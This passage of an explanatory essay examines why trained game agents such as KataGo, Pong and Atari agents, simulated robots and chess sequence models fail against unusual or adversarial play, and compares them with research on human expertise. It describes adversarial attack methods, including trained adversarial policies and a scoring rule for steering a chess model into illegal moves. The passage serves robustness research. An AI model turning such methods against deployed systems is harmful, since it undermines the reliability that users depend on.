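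Ju and colleagues also tested the networks on ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board. The outcome depends on which stones lie in the group's path, and these may be on the far side of the board. The researchers froze each network and trained an extra output to predict from its internal numbers whether the group would escape. The prediction was right 59.15% of the time for the convolutional network and 80.01% for the mixed one. Convolutional networks therefore seem to have trouble following stones over long distances even when there is no loop.

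### Self-play, rare rings or neural networks in general

Tseng and colleagues concluded that the remaining cause is either AlphaZero-style self-play or deep learning more generally. Self-play is a plausible cause because a program that plays only itself can learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games without ever encountering the positions where it fails.

But self-play can't be necessary for the error. Ju and colleagues trained both of their 19-by-19 networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play, and the convolutional one was badly wrong about rings. These networks were small and much weaker than KataGo, so they may have had other problems, but their scores for judging who owned the rings suggest the same kind of mistake.

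Large, vulnerable rings hardly ever occur in human games or self-play games, so rare data is the best-supported explanation. KataGo's judgements also changed after it trained on a few ring positions, which supports this explanation. Similarly, the transformer lost a game against a professional after misplaying the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated corner opening. Early versions of KataGo had trouble with the same opening until its training included positions from it. Tseng and colleagues had no access to those positions, and their program developed a similar weakness despite its different network.

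The scarcity of rings in the training data is only a partial explanation, because it doesn't explain why the networks need so many examples. Programs trained on many kinds of ring still lose to new variants, while people usually grasp the idea quickly. Part of the cause may therefore be the way neural networks learn from examples. Nobody has yet trained a strong Go program differently enough to test this possibility against the others.

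*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested a version of LoGos, a language model that recommends Go moves and explains them in words. A group is in atari when it has only one liberty left, and the model was less accurate at recognising this in larger groups. It also didn't reliably change its answers when the researchers changed the stones nearby. The result concerns large groups in general and is only weak evidence about rings, but it suggests that keeping track of a large group's liberties is also hard for trained models other than self-play networks.

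### Eyes in a loop

Wu's later comments put less weight on counting liberties. In his interview, published by Go Magic on 23 March 2026, he said people still aren't entirely sure why networks make this mistake. He also described a rule about eyes that fails on loops.

Some apparent eyes are false and don't count towards the two that a group needs. An eye is false if the opponent can threaten some of the stones around it and so force its owner to fill it in. Players often judge this from the four points diagonally next to the eye. The eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of them, and usually real otherwise.

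The rule fails on a shape called the two-headed dragon, a loop made of two chains of stones that meet at two eyes. Both eyes look false by the rule because the chains aren't connected at either one. But each chain touches both eyes, so if the opponent plays in one, both chains still have a liberty in the other and can't be captured. The eyes therefore work as real eyes, and the group lives. Wu notes that people also get this wrong at first.

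The rule alone can't explain the adversary's wins, because it would make a network treat a living loop as dead, whereas KataGo loses by treating a dying ring as safe. But it does show that loops can break more than one rule that works for ordinary groups. Wu seems to have suspected this early on. Wang and colleagues report that when he wrote extra training positions in December 2022, he varied both the number of liberties and the number of eyes that look false but are real.

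The problem is hard to solve with examples because the outcome of a fight around a ring can depend on many things: how many liberties each group has, which of them the groups share, how large the eyes are and whether a third or fourth group is involved. There may also be a ko, in which the players take turns capturing a single stone. Even if only eight such features mattered and each could take three values, there would be 3^8 = 6,561 combinations, before counting the size and position of the ring.

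Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. It still fails on some combinations when the ring is large enough, and he knows of no truly reliable way to prevent this.

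## Shortcuts in other trained agents

If KataGo's trouble with rings comes from the way neural networks learn from examples, agents trained on other games should have similar faults, and they do. Researchers know which rule one agent learned for Pong, a video game in which each player slides a paddle up and down one side of the screen to hit a ball back.

### Following the wrong paddle

Agents usually learn Pong by reinforcement learning, playing many times and adjusting their networks to make moves that led to points more likely. They practise against a paddle that the game controls. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, pointed out that this paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, so the heights of the paddle and ball are more than 99% correlated. An agent can therefore play well by keeping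 its paddle level with the other one and largely ignoring the ball.

The researchers came across this while testing an agent whose decisions people can read. Instead of the raw picture, the agent uses a list of the objects on the screen and their positions to compute relations, such as the distance between two objects, and chooses a move based on them. After training, the researchers turned the part that chooses the move into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about named quantities. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, which may have made the paddle the more reliable guide.

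To find out whether ordinary agents did the same, Delfosse and colleagues tested agents trained on normal Pong on two altered versions of the game. In one, the opposing paddle was invisible but kept playing. The agents dropped to about the level of random play, including those with standard networks that take only pixels as input. The agents also failed in the other version, where the opposing paddle stopped moving after it hit the ball.

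The agent's failure against a motionless paddle is better evidence of a shortcut than its failure against an invisible one. A missing paddle makes the picture unfamiliar, and an agent might fail for that reason alone. When the paddle stands still, every object looks normal and only the link between the paddle's movement and the ball's is gone. In normal play, the opposing paddle keeps following the ball's height as the ball flies towards the agent, so an agent that copies the paddle's height ends up in the right place. If the paddle stays where it hit the ball, the agent lines up with the spot the ball came from and misses any shot that isn't nearly level. A motionless opponent is also easier to beat, so a player who was watching the ball would have had no trouble.

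Researchers often use an importance map to check why an agent chooses its moves. The map highlights the parts of the screen that most affect the choice, but it doesn't show how the agent uses them. For the Pong agents, these maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, which a sensible player would also watch, so the agents seemed to be playing for good reasons. But an agent that moves to the ball's height and one that moves to the other paddle's height can produce similar maps, as long as the ball has some influence on both. Scores couldn't distinguish the two rules either, because both rules nearly always lead to the same move in normal games.

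The researchers then removed the opposing paddle from the list of objects and trained the readable agent again. The new agent played well whether or not the paddle was visible, by hitting steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching, so the information about the ball had been sufficient. This makes Pong a much clearer case than the rings in Go, where nobody has identified what the network computes instead of the right answer.

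Some strange habits are not shortcuts in this sense. In Kangaroo, another Atari game, a mother kangaroo must climb to the top floor to rescue her joey from monkeys. Agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys because that earns more points. They have correctly learned what the score rewards, and the fault lies in using the score to measure success at the rescue.

### Games made easier

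In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tested agents on modified versions of many Atari games to find out how common such failures are. Their tool, HackAtari, modifies a game by changing values in the console's memory while the game runs. It can, for example, stop the monkeys in Kangaroo from appearing.

Most earlier tests of this kind made the games harder. People also do worse when a game gets harder, so a lower score is little evidence of what an agent has understood. Delfosse and colleagues therefore concentrated on changes that make a game easier. A player who understands the game should then do at least as well as before, while an agent that relies on some accidental regularity may do worse if the change removes it. On the paper's web page, Delfosse and Blüml (2025) give the example of agents trained on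 normal traffic, which fail to cross a road where no cars are moving.

The researchers trained agents on the original games, using several learning methods and network designs, and then tested them on the changed versions without further training. They also gave 15 of the games to people, who practised the original version for 10 to 15 minutes before playing the changed one.

People scored higher on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games and lower in the other two. The best agent that learns from pixels used IMPALA, a DeepMind method that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. Even this agent lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

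Delfosse and colleagues give inconsistent participant counts. They report that 160 people completed the study and that they analyzed data from 128 of them, but their main text gives 134. They have not revised the paper since posting it in May 2025. The result is so lopsided that a difference of six people would hardly matter.

The order of play matters more, because everyone played the changed game last. Some of the improvement probably came from extra practice, since beginners improve quickly. People also remained weak players, so they had a lot to gain from an easier game, while an agent that already scores highly has little room to improve and much more room to get worse. These points make the human improvement less impressive, but they don't explain why an agent's score should collapse when its task gets easier.

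The study also included agents that receive lists of objects, like the readable Pong agent. Their scores dropped less, which makes sense for changes in appearance because recolouring an object doesn't move it. They still failed when the changes affected gameplay. The Pong tree helps to explain why, since it used the paddle's position even though it also had the ball's. An agent can receive a list of objects and still not learn which relation between them matters. People bring some expectations about that to a game they have never played.

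Delfosse and colleagues take the drops as evidence that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. That is well supported for Pong, but in the other games a drop could have a simpler cause. An agent that fails to cross an empty road may have learned to time its steps by the cars, which would be a shortcut, or its network may just give meaningless outputs for a kind of picture it has never seen. To tell these apart, researchers would have to propose a particular rule the agent might be using and break it while keeping everything else familiar, as Delfosse and colleagues did with the paddle.

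In a follow-up, *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) made such tests easier to run by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly. Agents trained on the rewritten games learned the same shortcuts as agents trained on the originals, for example in Kangaroo, so the shortcuts don't depend on small details of the old software. The researchers also trained agents on 15 of the games with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and then tested them on modified versions. The agents did worse on most of these, including simplified ones.

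In several games, agents that take pixels as input failed when the researchers swapped the pictures of the objects without changing the gameplay. This shows that the agents are sensitive to unfamiliar input, but it doesn't identify a particular shortcut. The researchers also warn that some changes alter the aim of a game or the best way to play it, so a lower score after those changes doesn't necessarily mean that the agent misunderstood the original. They didn't repeat the comparison with people.

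### Winning by lying down

Researchers made the Atari changes by editing the game, but an opponent can cause similar failures through its moves alone. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), four of whom later attacked KataGo, showed this in *Adversarial Policies* by attacking agents that control simulated humanlike robots. In one game a runner tries to get past a blocker, in another a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper, and in a third two sumo wrestlers try to make each other fall.

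The victims had trained against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers froze each victim and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. This took about eight hours on four processor cores.

The runner's own training had produced a blocker that won 47% of its games against the runner. The adversarial blocker won 86%, although it never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over too, although the two never touched. The adversarial goalkeeper also won from the ground. A wrestler who falls loses at once, so the wrestling adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. But against two other victims it won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did.

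The researchers suspected that the runner lost because of what it observed. They tested this by blinding the runner, replacing the opponent's position in its input with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the same adversary, but it did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of the time instead of 47%.

To test whether the victims lose to any unfamiliar opponent, Gleave and colleagues matched them against opponents that moved at random or went limp. These opponents won less than 1% of the time in the running and wrestling games, so strangeness alone wasn't enough to beat the victims there. They won 30% to 50% of the time in the penalty game, but a limp goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker misses, so this may only mean that the kickers were poor.

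The researchers also recorded the 128 outputs of the internal units in each victim's network at each moment. They fitted a statistical model to the values from play against a normal opponent, then used it to measure how unusual the values were against other opponents. The adversaries produced the most unusual values, which fits the idea that they push the network into states it never reached in training. But opponents that moved at random produced values that were almost as unusual and still lost nearly every game. In the wrestling game between humanlike robots, even some normal opponents produced values as unusual as the random ones did. So unusual activity can't be the whole explanation. It also matters which unusual state the adversary causes, and the adversary had 20 million steps to search for a harmful one.

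The blinding test nearly demonstrates a shortcut, since the runner uses the opponent's position in a way that helps against familiar opponents and hurts against the adversary. Unlike in Pong, nobody has identified the rule the runner follows. The attack worked less well on four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the adversary can influence less of what the victim observes, since its joint positions make up 15 numbers, compared with 24 for the humanlike body. The two kinds of robot also differ in how they move and balance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

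Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversary won by lying where the runner would trip over it, instead of confusing the runner from a distance as the first had.

### Legal chess moves that draw illegal replies

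A chess sequence model is built like a language model, but it reads lists of moves instead of text. It learns to predict the next move without being given the rules or shown a board. If it has learned the rules, it should reply with a legal move to any legal sequence, however bad the moves.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained and tested 24 such models, using six collections of games and four training methods. The models trained on large collections looked excellent by the usual measure, the share of predicted moves that are legal. On games they hadn't seen, that share was between 99.75% and 99.98%, or one illegal move in every 400 to 5,000.

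The researchers then had an adversary play White against each model. The adversary makes only legal moves, and it succeeds if the model ever replies with an illegal one. In its strongest form, it gives each of its own legal moves *a* the score

score(a) = max M(b | s, a), over all replies b that would be illegal

where *s* is the game so far and M(b | s, a) is the probability that the model gives to the reply *b*. It then plays the move with the highest score. In other words, it looks one move ahead for the position in which the model is most tempted to break the rules.

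Against a model trained on 10 million random games, this adversary succeeded in 97.2% of its games. A model trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess held up much better, until the researchers changed the opening. At first they had started each game with ten moves from the model's training data. When they started with random legal moves instead, the Lichess model broke the rules far more often:

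| Opening before the test | Illegal reply to the adversary | Illegal reply to random moves |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 moves from a training game | about 38% | 10.7% |
| 20 random moves | 66.7% | 24.4% |
| 40 random moves | 78.5% | 36.0% |
| 60 random moves | 86.4% | 49.5% |

Balogh and Jelasity think that the model had learned what people usually play rather than what the rules allow. Good moves are always legal, so a model that predicts good moves will rarely break a rule in a normal game. That would be a shortcut, and the table fits it, but the table would also fit a model whose predictions simply got worse in unfamiliar positions, and the researchers didn't separate the two explanations. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, however, because the models trained on random games had seen mostly bizarre positions and the adversary still beat them nearly every time.

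Another failure clearly involves unfamiliar input. None of the training games was longer than 150 moves, and many of the models became extremely unreliable once a game passed that length, even though the rules of chess stay the same. Models of this design learn separate parameters for each place in a sequence, and training may never have adjusted the parameters for the later places.

The researchers also trained a simple decoder to predict from a model's internal numbers which piece stood on each square, and had another adversary choose moves that made the decoder as wrong as possible. This attack was weak. When it did get the Lichess model to make an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the decoded board too. The model therefore contained the information needed to reject the move but evidently made little use of it. Importance maps had misled researchers in a similar way with Pong,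 by highlighting the ball although the agent hardly relied on it.

### Language models and strange play

Large language models might cope better with strange play than an agent that has only ever played one game, because their training text includes rule books, strategy guides and game records. The simplest odd opponent is one that moves at random. *LLM CHESS* (2025) reports that most language models couldn't consistently beat such an opponent at chess, and that only one model won every game. Models that reason at length before answering did far better than the rest. These results mainly show that many language models of 2025 were poor at chess, so they aren't comparable to KataGo's losses.

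Even models that reason can struggle in unfamiliar positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that GPT-5 with a moderate amount of reasoning proposed illegal moves in more than 10% of positions unlike those in real games, even though it used about five times as much reasoning there as in familiar positions. The researchers accept that people would probably choose weaker moves on such boards too, but argue that someone who knows the rules would get slower without breaking them more often. That seems plausible, but nobody tested people on these positions. The experiment shows that the model failed on unfamiliar input, but not what rule it was following to choose its moves.

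*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports contrary evidence from disguised versions of tic-tac-toe, a much simpler game than chess. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, this is exactly tic-tac-toe. A model that had only memorised positions should play the disguised versions noticeably worse, but the models often adapted. However, tic-tac-toe is small enough for a model to work out its moves afresh, which is much harder in chess.

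*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) presents a poker agent built on a language model that can use outside tools. Its training positions came from games against a random opponent, so it had seen plenty of bad play, and it did consistently better than several other poker programs and language models. The researchers conclude that it copes well with noisy play. But none of those opponents had trained to find this agent's weaknesses, so the result is comparable to KataGo's record before anyone attacked it.

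Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, studied how language models adapt to an opponent in a hide-and-seek game where both players choose between two places in each of 50 rounds. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse. One model trained by reinforcement learning earned 38.3 points a match as seeker against an opponent that repeats a choice after winning and switches after losing. It earned 1.0 against an opponent that tries to predict how the other player learns, and it lost 8.6 points a match against GPT-5.4. The model seems to have learned habits that suit a predictable opponent, but the researchers had no scores from before this training, so they can't say how much of the pattern the training produced.

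GPT-5.4 had a different difficulty. On 54 decisions taken from recorded matches, it picked the best choice 66.7% of the time when it had to judge the opponent from the record of play, and 96.3% of the time when Xie and colleagues told it what the opponent currently expected. The sample is small, but it suggests that the model could exploit an opponent's expectations when given them and had trouble working out what the opponent was doing.

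## How skilled players represent a position

Many trained agents fail when a familiar regularity disappears, such as a Pong paddle always following the ball. Skilled people depend on familiar patterns too. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, mostly with chess players, and found that a master's quick grasp of a position comes largely from having seen similar ones. But people also know the rules and what follows from them, and this knowledge more likely explains why they seldom lose to odd opponents.

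### Chunks

In the best-known experiment, a player looks at a position from a real game for about five seconds and then rebuilds it from memory on an empty board. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, while players below master level did much worse. When choosing a move, masters were better at thinking of the right possibilities, though they didn't consider more of them than weaker players did.

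In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory test with one master, one Class A player (a strong amateur) and one beginner. The positions came from around the 21st move of published games and had 24 to 26 pieces. After one look, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the Class A player 8 and the beginner 4.

The master did worse than de Groot's masters, probably because some positions came from weaker players' games or from the middle of an exchange of captures. He said positions that looked "unreasonable" troubled him. On nine calmer positions from master games, his score rose from 62% to 81% of the pieces. Fairly small departures from the positions he knew therefore seem to have hurt his recall.

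Short-term memory holds only a few items at once, so Chase and Simon proposed that a master stores several pieces as one item, a *chunk*. To find the chunks, they filmed the players and timed the gaps between placements. They treated a pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk. Pieces that a player placed in quick succession were usually related in several ways, such as standing side by side, defending each other or being of the same colour and type. Pieces separated by a long pause were related little more often than chance would predict.

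In middle-game positions, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. The master had 77 chunks in all, and 60 of them were of three very common types: pawn chains, the usual arrangement of pieces around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

The master recalled 7.7 chunks per position, while the other two players recalled fewer than 6. This doesn't fit the idea that short-term memory has room for a fixed number of chunks, because all three players should then have recalled the same number.

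### Templates

Later experiments produced more evidence against the theory. Masters still remembered a position well when they did a different task between seeing it and rebuilding it. They could also recall several boards seen one after another. Both results are hard to explain if everything they remember has to fit into a few places in short-term memory.

In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon explain these results with *templates*, larger patterns that develop from chunks a player meets very often. A template has a core of pieces always in the same place and slots for details that vary. CHREST, a computer program that implements the theory, learned one template with a core of 13 pieces, including White's pawns on c4 and e4 and Black's bishop on g7. When given a position of this type, the program filled some of the slots with the white king on g1, a white rook on e1 and a black knight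 on d7.

Filling a slot takes about a quarter of a second, while storing a new chunk in long-term memory takes about eight seconds. A master who recognises the type of position therefore knows almost immediately where a dozen pieces are and can quickly add others. To test the theory, Gobet and Simon showed positions to 20 players for between 1 and 60 seconds. After one second, masters remembered about as much as players one grade below them did after ten seconds, and only slightly less than Class A players did after thirty.

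Templates usually represent well-known openings after 10 or 15 moves. An opponent who plays strangely from the start will probably lead the game away from all of them, because slots allow for variations in a familiar arrangement but not for a completely different one. The master would then have to rely on smaller chunks and would lose much of this speed.

### Random boards

To test whether De Groot's masters simply had better memories than other people, researchers put the pieces on random squares. Chase and Simon's master then placed only about two pieces correctly, while the beginner placed about three. Psychology textbooks later taught that experts lose their whole advantage when the material is random.

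Stronger chess players recall even random positions slightly better than weaker players do, although textbooks had said otherwise. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments with random boards and found that the strongest group of players had outperformed the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment. Most of the studies had tested too few players to detect such a small difference reliably.

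Still, the stronger player's advantage is much smaller on random boards. If two players are 400 Elo points apart, the stronger one should score about 91% in games between them. That player remembers about five more pieces than the weaker one on positions from real games, but only about one more on random boards.

The pattern is similar outside chess. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, reviewed 55 experiments in games, music, programming, sport and other fields. Experts remembered more random material than novices in 49 of them. In the studies with enough data, the correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41. It fell to 0.29 after a correction for weak results that had probably gone unpublished, which means expertise accounts for only about 8% of the variation in recall.

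Experts probably keep this small advantage because a few familiar patterns appear on a random board by chance. Computer simulations support this explanation, and a study of programmers gives an example. McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981), in *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers*, showed people a 31-line program with its lines either in normal order or shuffled. Experts recalled far more of the normal program than beginners did, but not significantly more of the shuffled one. Only three experts saw each version, so the test could easily have missed a small advantage. But the experts who saw the shuffled program tended to remember some lines of a familiar loop that had ended up near one another.

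Gobet and Simon also considered whether strong players have special strategies for uncommon positions. Such strategies would be very useful against an odd opponent, but the researchers knew of no specific evidence for them.

These experiments show that a master's first impression depends heavily on the position being familiar, much as KataGo's evaluations depend on the kinds of position that arise in self-play. They don't show that the master would play badly in strange positions. A player who can't rebuild a random board after seeing it for five seconds may still find a good move on it in five minutes. An odd opponent also chooses only half the moves, so the master's own pieces can stay in fairly normal places.

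### Go players and the purpose of moves

Judith Reitman looked for chunks in Go by testing one master and one beginner in *Skilled perception in Go* (1976). Chase and Simon's method didn't work there, because no single length of pause divided either player's recall into consistent chunks. She also had players circle the stones that belonged together. Her results suggested that Go players see overlapping clusters, whereas the chunks in chess seemed to be separate or nested. This makes sense for Go, since one stone can help surround an enemy group and also protect a corner. But the conclusion rests on very few players, and McKeithen and colleagues later pointed out that the circles are only as reliable as people's reports of their own thinking.

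In *Memory Performance of Master Go Players*, Burmeister, Saito and colleagues tested three very strong amateurs on the openings of professional games. The stones appeared on a screen one at a time, and the players then had to replay them in the same order. One player, an 8-dan, did very well even at one second per stone, and his recall dropped clearly only at half a second per stone.

He said he had made up a story about the game as the stones appeared, and remembered moves because they made sense in the story. The few moves that made no sense stood out and were easier to remember. Another player said he had remembered what the professionals were thinking. In a separate task, the 8-dan saw only the first stone of a game and had to work out the rest, with the computer correcting his mistakes. At times he entered a series of moves before any corrections appeared, and nearly all the moves were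 right.

Players who follow a game in this way have some protection against odd play, because they notice moves that don't seem to have a purpose. But noticing an odd move can also disrupt their memory of the game. One move surprised the 8-dan, and he later misplaced the move just before it. It is also unclear how well a player could follow the game as a story against KataGo's adversary, which plays apparently pointless moves for most of the game. The player might look for a reason behind these moves, or might decide that the opponent is weak and stop paying attention. Burmeister and colleagues used only professional games, so their experiment didn't test this.

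### Principles that don't depend on shape

Beginners in Go learn the capture rule on their first day, and it applies to two stones in a corner as much as to a ring of thirty stones in the middle of the board. Someone who has heard the rule and seen a few captures can therefore apply it to a shape they have never seen. To count the liberties of a ring, they can trace it with a finger, count each adjacent empty point once and stop where they started, which avoids the double counting that Wu suspects in KataGo's network.

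This describes what the rule makes possible, not what researchers have observed players doing. The closest evidence is Pelrine's estimate that someone who had played for a few months might have saved the ring that KataGo lost. People also rely on heuristics that don't follow strictly from the rules, so many misjudge a two-headed dragon when they first see one.

Research on physics problems gives better evidence that people can learn to look past appearances. *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) is the classic study. Wolf (2012) summarises its finding in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*. Novices sort problems by surface features, such as ramps or pendulums, while experts sort them by the physical principle that solves them, such as the conservation of energy.

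Suppose people are sorting three physics problems. The first is to find how fast a block is moving when it reaches the bottom of a smooth ramp, the second is to find how much friction keeps a block from sliding down a ramp, and the third is to find the top speed of a weight bouncing on a spring. A novice would probably group the two ramp problems, but an expert would group the first problem with the spring problem because conservation of energy solves both. *Teaching the science of learning* uses three of the problems from the original study to make the same point.

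McKeithen and colleagues found a similar difference among programmers. They asked people to learn 21 words from a programming language and recall them many times, then looked at which words each person always recalled together. Some beginners had linked the words into phrases of ordinary English, such as "true is real then false". The experts' groupings closely resembled one another and reflected what the words do in a program.

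A player who sees positions in terms of principles should be harder to fool with an unusual shape. However, the novices in these studies went by appearances, so people evidently have to learn to see principles. In physics, learning which principle matters takes years of study. Go players have an easier time with rings because the principle they need is one of the basic rules. The studies also gave people time to think, so they don't show whether an expert notices the right principle during a game when nothing seems wrong.

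### Games without familiar objects

People also bring a lot of everyday knowledge to a game. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps by removing it piece by piece. They built a video game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and monsters, but they did not tell players the goal. They made versions of the game with the same underlying structure and shortest route, and a different group of 120 people played each one.

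| What the researchers changed | Average time in minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders were plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space was disguised, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
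| Objects were plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues were missing | 20 | 40 |

In the normal game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes, slowed people down more than blocks with no meaning did.

The most general knowledge mattered most. People did worse when they couldn't tell where the objects were than when they could see the objects but couldn't identify them. They also relied on the assumption that things that look alike behave alike. Without it, finding one ladder didn't help a player find the others.

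When every visual clue was gone, people wandered almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep others playing. The averages for this version may therefore make it look easier than it was. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the route.

Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game. People finished the game after about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when new graphics disguised the objects. The agent needed about 4 million actions with either set of graphics. Its learning slowed substantially only when similar objects no longer looked alike, probably because convolutional networks process similar patches of the screen in similar ways.

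The agent learned each version from scratch, so it had no earlier knowledge for the new graphics to disrupt. Its unchanged performance therefore doesn't show that it was more robust than the people. The Atari agents that failed on simplified games had learned the original games before playing the changed ones. The people in Dubey's study were in a similar position, since the new graphics made their lifetime of experience useless.

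Human skill at unfamiliar games therefore depends on some things staying familiar. An odd opponent in Go changes much less of the game than Dubey and colleagues did in their experiment. The stones look the same and captures work the same way, so a person's general knowledge of the game still applies when the arrangement of stones is new. This may be a large part of why odd moves do people so little harm, though the experiment had no opponents who chose their moves.

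Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the aim was to reach her, and went straight there. This ended the game before they could find the rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Skilled chess players make a related mistake when a familiar solution keeps them from finding a better one, which is known as the Einstellung effect.

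### Working out a new game

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis, Tenenbaum and colleagues propose a *theory-based* account of how people put such knowledge to use so quickly. In this account, a person who starts a new game forms a rough theory of what kinds of object there are, what happens when they touch and what counts as winning. The person then tries things out to fill the gaps in the theory, and uses it to plan.

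A player who dies once on a spike will avoid every other spike, including ones in places they haven't reached yet. An agent that only learns which actions have worked in which situations may have to die on many spikes before it learns to avoid them. Researchers have also built artificial agents that learn games as the player does, by forming a theory of how the game works.

In the video games, players learned slowly when they couldn't tell which objects were of the same kind, as this account predicts. But the results would also fit a simpler explanation, that people just have good habits for exploring, such as heading for anything that stands out. Dubey and colleagues didn't try to distinguish between the two explanations.

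If people do understand Go through a theory of this kind, they have an advantage over a network that has learned from typical positions. The theory still applies after a strange move, so they can use it to work out what the move threatens.

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) supports the idea that people can reason sensibly about a game without practice. It reports experiments with more than 1,000 people and 121 two-player board games, almost all of them new to the participants. Some people judged how fair or fun a game would be before anyone had played it. Others chose moves in their first game, or watched a game and predicted what the players should do. Their answers were systematic, and the researchers argue that people make good use of limited thinking by quickly imagining how a game might go, only a few moves ahead.

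These games were all played on a grid and somewhat resembled tic-tac-toe or Connect Four, so people could draw on games they already knew. The study also tested how people deal with new rules, which is different from facing strange moves in a game they have played for years. A long-time player has habits that a beginner hasn't formed, and those habits can get in the way. A more direct test would be to teach people the rules of Go, let some of them practise on ordinary positions, and then compare how well each group judges rings they have never seen.

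## Looking ahead as a check on first judgement

A first impression of a position can be wrong, whether it comes from a master's memory or from a network, so people and programs both check it by working out what might happen next. This usually works very well for KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimate that searching 512 visits a move makes it about 1,760 Elo points stronger than its network alone and more than 600 points stronger than the best human. But the cyclic adversary won most of its games even against KataGo at 10 million visits.

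### How the search chooses what to examine

At each position in its tree, the search gives every legal move *m* a score and follows the move with the highest one:

score(m) = V(m) + c · P(m) · √N / (1 + n(m))

The adversary follows this rule, slightly simplified here, on its own turns. V(m) is the move's average value so far, P(m) is its policy probability, N is the number of visits to the current position, and n(m) is the number of visits to the move. A larger *c* gives more weight to moves the search has seldom tried.

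An untried move has no average value yet, so KataGo starts it at the average value of the current position minus a penalty, which grows with the total policy probability of the moves already tried. So once the search has tried the obvious moves, the others start at a disadvantage.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can affect a move that the network overlooks. Suppose that *c* is 1, values are chances of winning, and the network favours a move with a value of 0.98 and a probability of 0.95. Another move would save a ring of stones, but its starting value is 0.90 and its probability is only 0.001. For simplicity, assume all visits go to the favoured move until the saving move has the higher score.

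| Visits so far | Score of the favoured move | Score of the saving move |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1.074 | 0.910 |
| 1,600 | 1.004 | 0.940 |
| 4,096 | 0.995 | 0.964 |
| 8,200 | 0.990 | 0.991 |

The search first examines the saving move after about 8,200 visits, twice as many as KataGo used per move when it lost 97.3% of its games. If the values stay the same, the search examines the move again after about 29,300 visits. The saving move gets about 12 of the first million visits.

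### When the danger is several moves away

Evaluating the saving move once is not enough, because the network already rates the ring as safe and so assigns little extra value to a move that protects it. The search will change its choice only when its estimate of the favoured move falls, and that requires finding how the opponent can capture the ring.

The same rule guides the search on the opponent's turns, with the values reversed. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe, the moves that surround it look wasted and also get low probabilities. Suppose the opponent needs two such moves, each with the same numbers as the saving move in the example. The search first tries one of them after about 8,200 visits. It tries the second only when the position after the first has had about 8,200 visits. Because visits to a neglected move grow only with the square root of the total, reaching the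 second move would take about 430 billion visits.

Real searches usually do much better than this, because the values change along the way. KataGo's network often detects the danger just before the capture. When the search gets that far, the line looks good for the opponent and gets more visits. The value at the top of the tree still changes slowly, because it is an average over all visits. One lost position among 4,000 visits lowers an average of 0.98 only to 0.9798.

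Averaging also fails to remove the network's error about the ring. Unrelated errors would largely cancel out over thousands of positions, but the ring is present in nearly all the positions that the search examines, and the network makes the same error about it each time. The search applies the rules of capture exactly, so it can correct the network, but only in lines that it follows far enough.

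### How much search KataGo needed

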